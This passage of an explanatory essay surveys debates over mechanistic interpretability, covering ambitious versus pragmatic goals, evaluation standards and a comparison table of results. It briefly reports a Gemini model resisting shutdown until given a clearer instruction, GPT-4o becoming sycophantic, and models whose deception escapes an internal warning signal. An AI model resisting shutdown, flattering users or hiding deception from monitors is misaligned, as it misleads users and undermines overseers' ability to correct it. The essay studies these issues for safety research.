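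The team accepts that the critic may be right about where the biggest breakthroughs come from, and its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. But it argues that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should probably do something else. Another participant in the debate argues that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

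The DeepMind team's favourite example partly supports the critic. The Anthropic group behind the evaluation-awareness work usually starts from a puzzling behaviour and tries things until it understands it. The group's leader, Jack Lindsey, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team considers this group unusually successful and attributes that to circumstances most researchers don't share. The case for using tasks to test findings is therefore stronger than the case for using them to choose research.

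### Zero on the strictest tests

Leo Gao defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. He speaks for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He sets harder tests there than anyone else in this debate, and he remains optimistic even though he reports that every existing method scores zero on them.

He can be both because he judges progress by its direction. He points out that people who build AI systems have no agreed definition of general intelligence, yet their systems have improved very quickly on imperfect benchmarks. On this view, the shrinking of circuits since 2022 is real progress, even if no circuit would pass the final exam. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

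Gao gives two reasons for wanting full understanding when partial understanding is already useful. First, full understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time gets small, possibly misleading clues. With a debugger, the programmer can see the program's whole state and may discover several false assumptions at once. Second, future models will differ from current ones. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until it works can't tell which changes would break it again, because they don't know why the fix works.

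These are good reasons to want full understanding, but the evidence that it is coming is the trend in circuits, which covers a few behaviours chosen for their simplicity, in networks trained to be simple. The DeepMind team describes networks as having some legible structure, which drives the main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks nearly all the successes so far concern the legible part. Gao's circuits are consistent with that description. His case would be much stronger if the explained share of a whole network grew even as the tests got stricter.

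### Too much detail for any person

A commenter on Gao's essay questions the goal of full understanding. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argues, nobody can achieve it, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind.

The commenter argues that even someone who looks up only the details relevant to each question would need to understand the whole model to be certain of an answer, because something elsewhere in the model could invalidate it. The commenter is also less hopeful than before about settling for answers that are probably right, because some parts of a model compensate when another part fails and some attention heads work against the model's own answer. Anyone who settles for probable answers, the commenter adds, might as well call the work pragmatic.

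Another commenter defends the ambitious goal on the basis of its potential. Pragmatic methods find a warning signal, such as a direction for deception, and developers then select or train models that don't set it off. This favors models whose deception the signal misses. If developers understood the cause of the deception, they could fix it directly and would depend less on the signal. The commenter thinks current research is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI.

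This reply is about value, but the objection was about feasibility, which the modular addition networks address more directly. Yip and colleagues could rule out large hidden errors in the neuron layer because a short formula described all the neurons at once. Nobody has to hold every detail in mind if the details follow a rule. It is not known whether large language models are regular enough for this, and the individual facts they have to memorise probably aren't. The objection therefore seems right about complete understanding of a model's knowledge, but may be wrong about the mechanisms that use that knowledge.

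It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. A 2023 paper explained the networks' algorithm using representation theory. In 2024, other researchers argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. A third paper found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. If small networks took three careful attempts to explain, a single convincing account of a language model should not count as final.

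Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who report finding no deception circuit state where they looked, for example among the connections with the top 10% of importance scores. If they examined only 30% of a model's computations, there could still be such a circuit in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues also warn that insisting on complete understanding before release could delay useful systems that ordinary safeguards already make safe enough. They rate ambitious work high on robustness to deception and low on scalability, and pragmatic work medium on robustness and high on scalability, although these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

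### Whether the effort was misguided

Unlike the others, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the search for mechanistic explanations itself misguided. He left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021 and described the DeepMind team's change of course as "entirely foreseeable". He also blames the field's culture for letting one approach dominate for years. The DeepMind team's results support his doubts about SAEs, but they are weaker support for his wider claim, since the team still wants to study model internals and thinks that partial understanding has produced useful tools.

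Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several arguments that could support a verdict like Hendrycks's. One is that a faithful explanation of a complex system must be too complex to be useful. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison is encouraging, but biologists don't usually promise to explain a whole organism, so their example supports partial explanations at several levels more than it supports Gao's goal.

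Potts disputes the charge that interpretability has not improved AI by citing examples. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers who studied how transformers represent the positions of words found schemes that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts uses the second example to argue against the "bitter lesson", the view that simply scaling up general methods always beats designs based on human insight, because he says scaling the old scheme would not have been enough.

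Potts writes that he still has no safety success for interpretability to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, this work did not involve any circuit or internal direction. If Potts had to assess a model's risks himself, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working.

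His verdicts depend on how broadly he defines the field. He counts free-form analysis as interpretability when he defends the field's record on improving models, but he says interpretability did not help with GPT-4o, where free-form analysis found the causes. Using the broad definition throughout would give him his safety success, while the narrow one would exclude some of his other examples. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the month after his essay, comes closer to the success he was missing, because the auditors used internal directions to investigate a commercial model before its release.

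### Standards for claims

Two 2026 papers co-authored by Barez propose settling such disputes by agreeing on standards first. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires that an experiment could prove a claim about a network wrong (falsifiable), that the claim holds up in repeated runs and on somewhat different data (reproducible), and that it can be used to predict what the model will do in untested situations (predictive).

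One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form of "doctor". Suppose one neuron causes the masculine form, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, in which case it would just pass on the person's gender. To find out which, a researcher would have to test sentences about female doctors or about men who aren't doctors. A researcher with a predictive understanding of the model could notice that its directions for gender and profession overlap, and expect errors in translating sentences about female doctors before anyone had seen one.

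Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts that experts have chosen, then base their answers on those concepts. Attention maps show which words an attention head draws on. No family of methods meets all three standards.

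The paper gives no scoring procedure for its table, so the entries are best read as informed opinion. Some of them hide a lot of variation. For example, the "no" for SAEs ignores that some kinds are much more stable than others. Falsifiability is also a property of claims more than of methods. The claim that a latent responds to references to coffee is clearly falsifiable, and it was falsified when the latent responded to the word "coffin". The table also omits circuits, which have produced some of the clearest predictions, such as that the sparse network would make errors on long nested lists.

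The survey by Barez and colleagues turns similar concerns into a scheme with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects of changing the parts? | correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | share of prompts on which changing them has a clear effect |
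| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | gain in accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

Researchers would report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines such as random directions. This would make it harder to publish only the favorable results. For example, if a method had accurate descriptions but unstable latents, researchers would have to report both.

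Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only reasonable ones, that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and that results depend on the task. A full evaluation is also expensive, especially the studies with people. Their measure of specificity shows how much the choices matter:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{size of the effect on the target behaviour}}{\text{total size of the effects on all behaviours tested}}$$

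Suppose ablating a feature changes a model's refusal score by 0.4 and its arithmetic score by 0.1. If researchers test only these two behaviours, specificity, measured here as refusal's share of the total change, is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If they add three more behaviours that each change by 0.1, specificity falls to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, although the feature is the same.

The scheme also has no rule for combining the five results. Gao would probably care most about completeness, while an auditor might accept a low completeness score for a direction that reliably exposes misbehaviour. Shared measurements could end disputes about the second and third steps, but people with different goals could still disagree about the fourth.

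### The same results under four measures

| Result | Features catalogued | Share explained | Tasks won | Predictions confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs on language models | about 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet | for an SAE on GPT-4, 98.2% compared with zeroing the layer, but performance matching only 10% of the training compute | no average gain over ordinary probes on 113 datasets; some success at discovery | the expected advantage on unfamiliar harmful requests did not appear |
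| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 directions, 10 of them latents | a small part of the variation in behaviour | helped auditors interpret a doubtful safety test, with no clear advantage for latents | subtracting some directions exposed misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of responses |
| Circuits in weight-sparse networks | 12 nodes for closing quotation marks | most of a few simple behaviours, little of the whole network | no practical task yet | errors on long nested lists, also in ordinary networks |
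| Modular addition | ten directions for five frequencies | 93–98% of the variance along those directions | none, since people can already add | deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing |
| Gemini's resistance to shutdown | none | none of the internal computation | explained a worrying behaviour from written reasoning and prompts | a clearer instruction ended the resistance in Gemini, but not in every Codex model |
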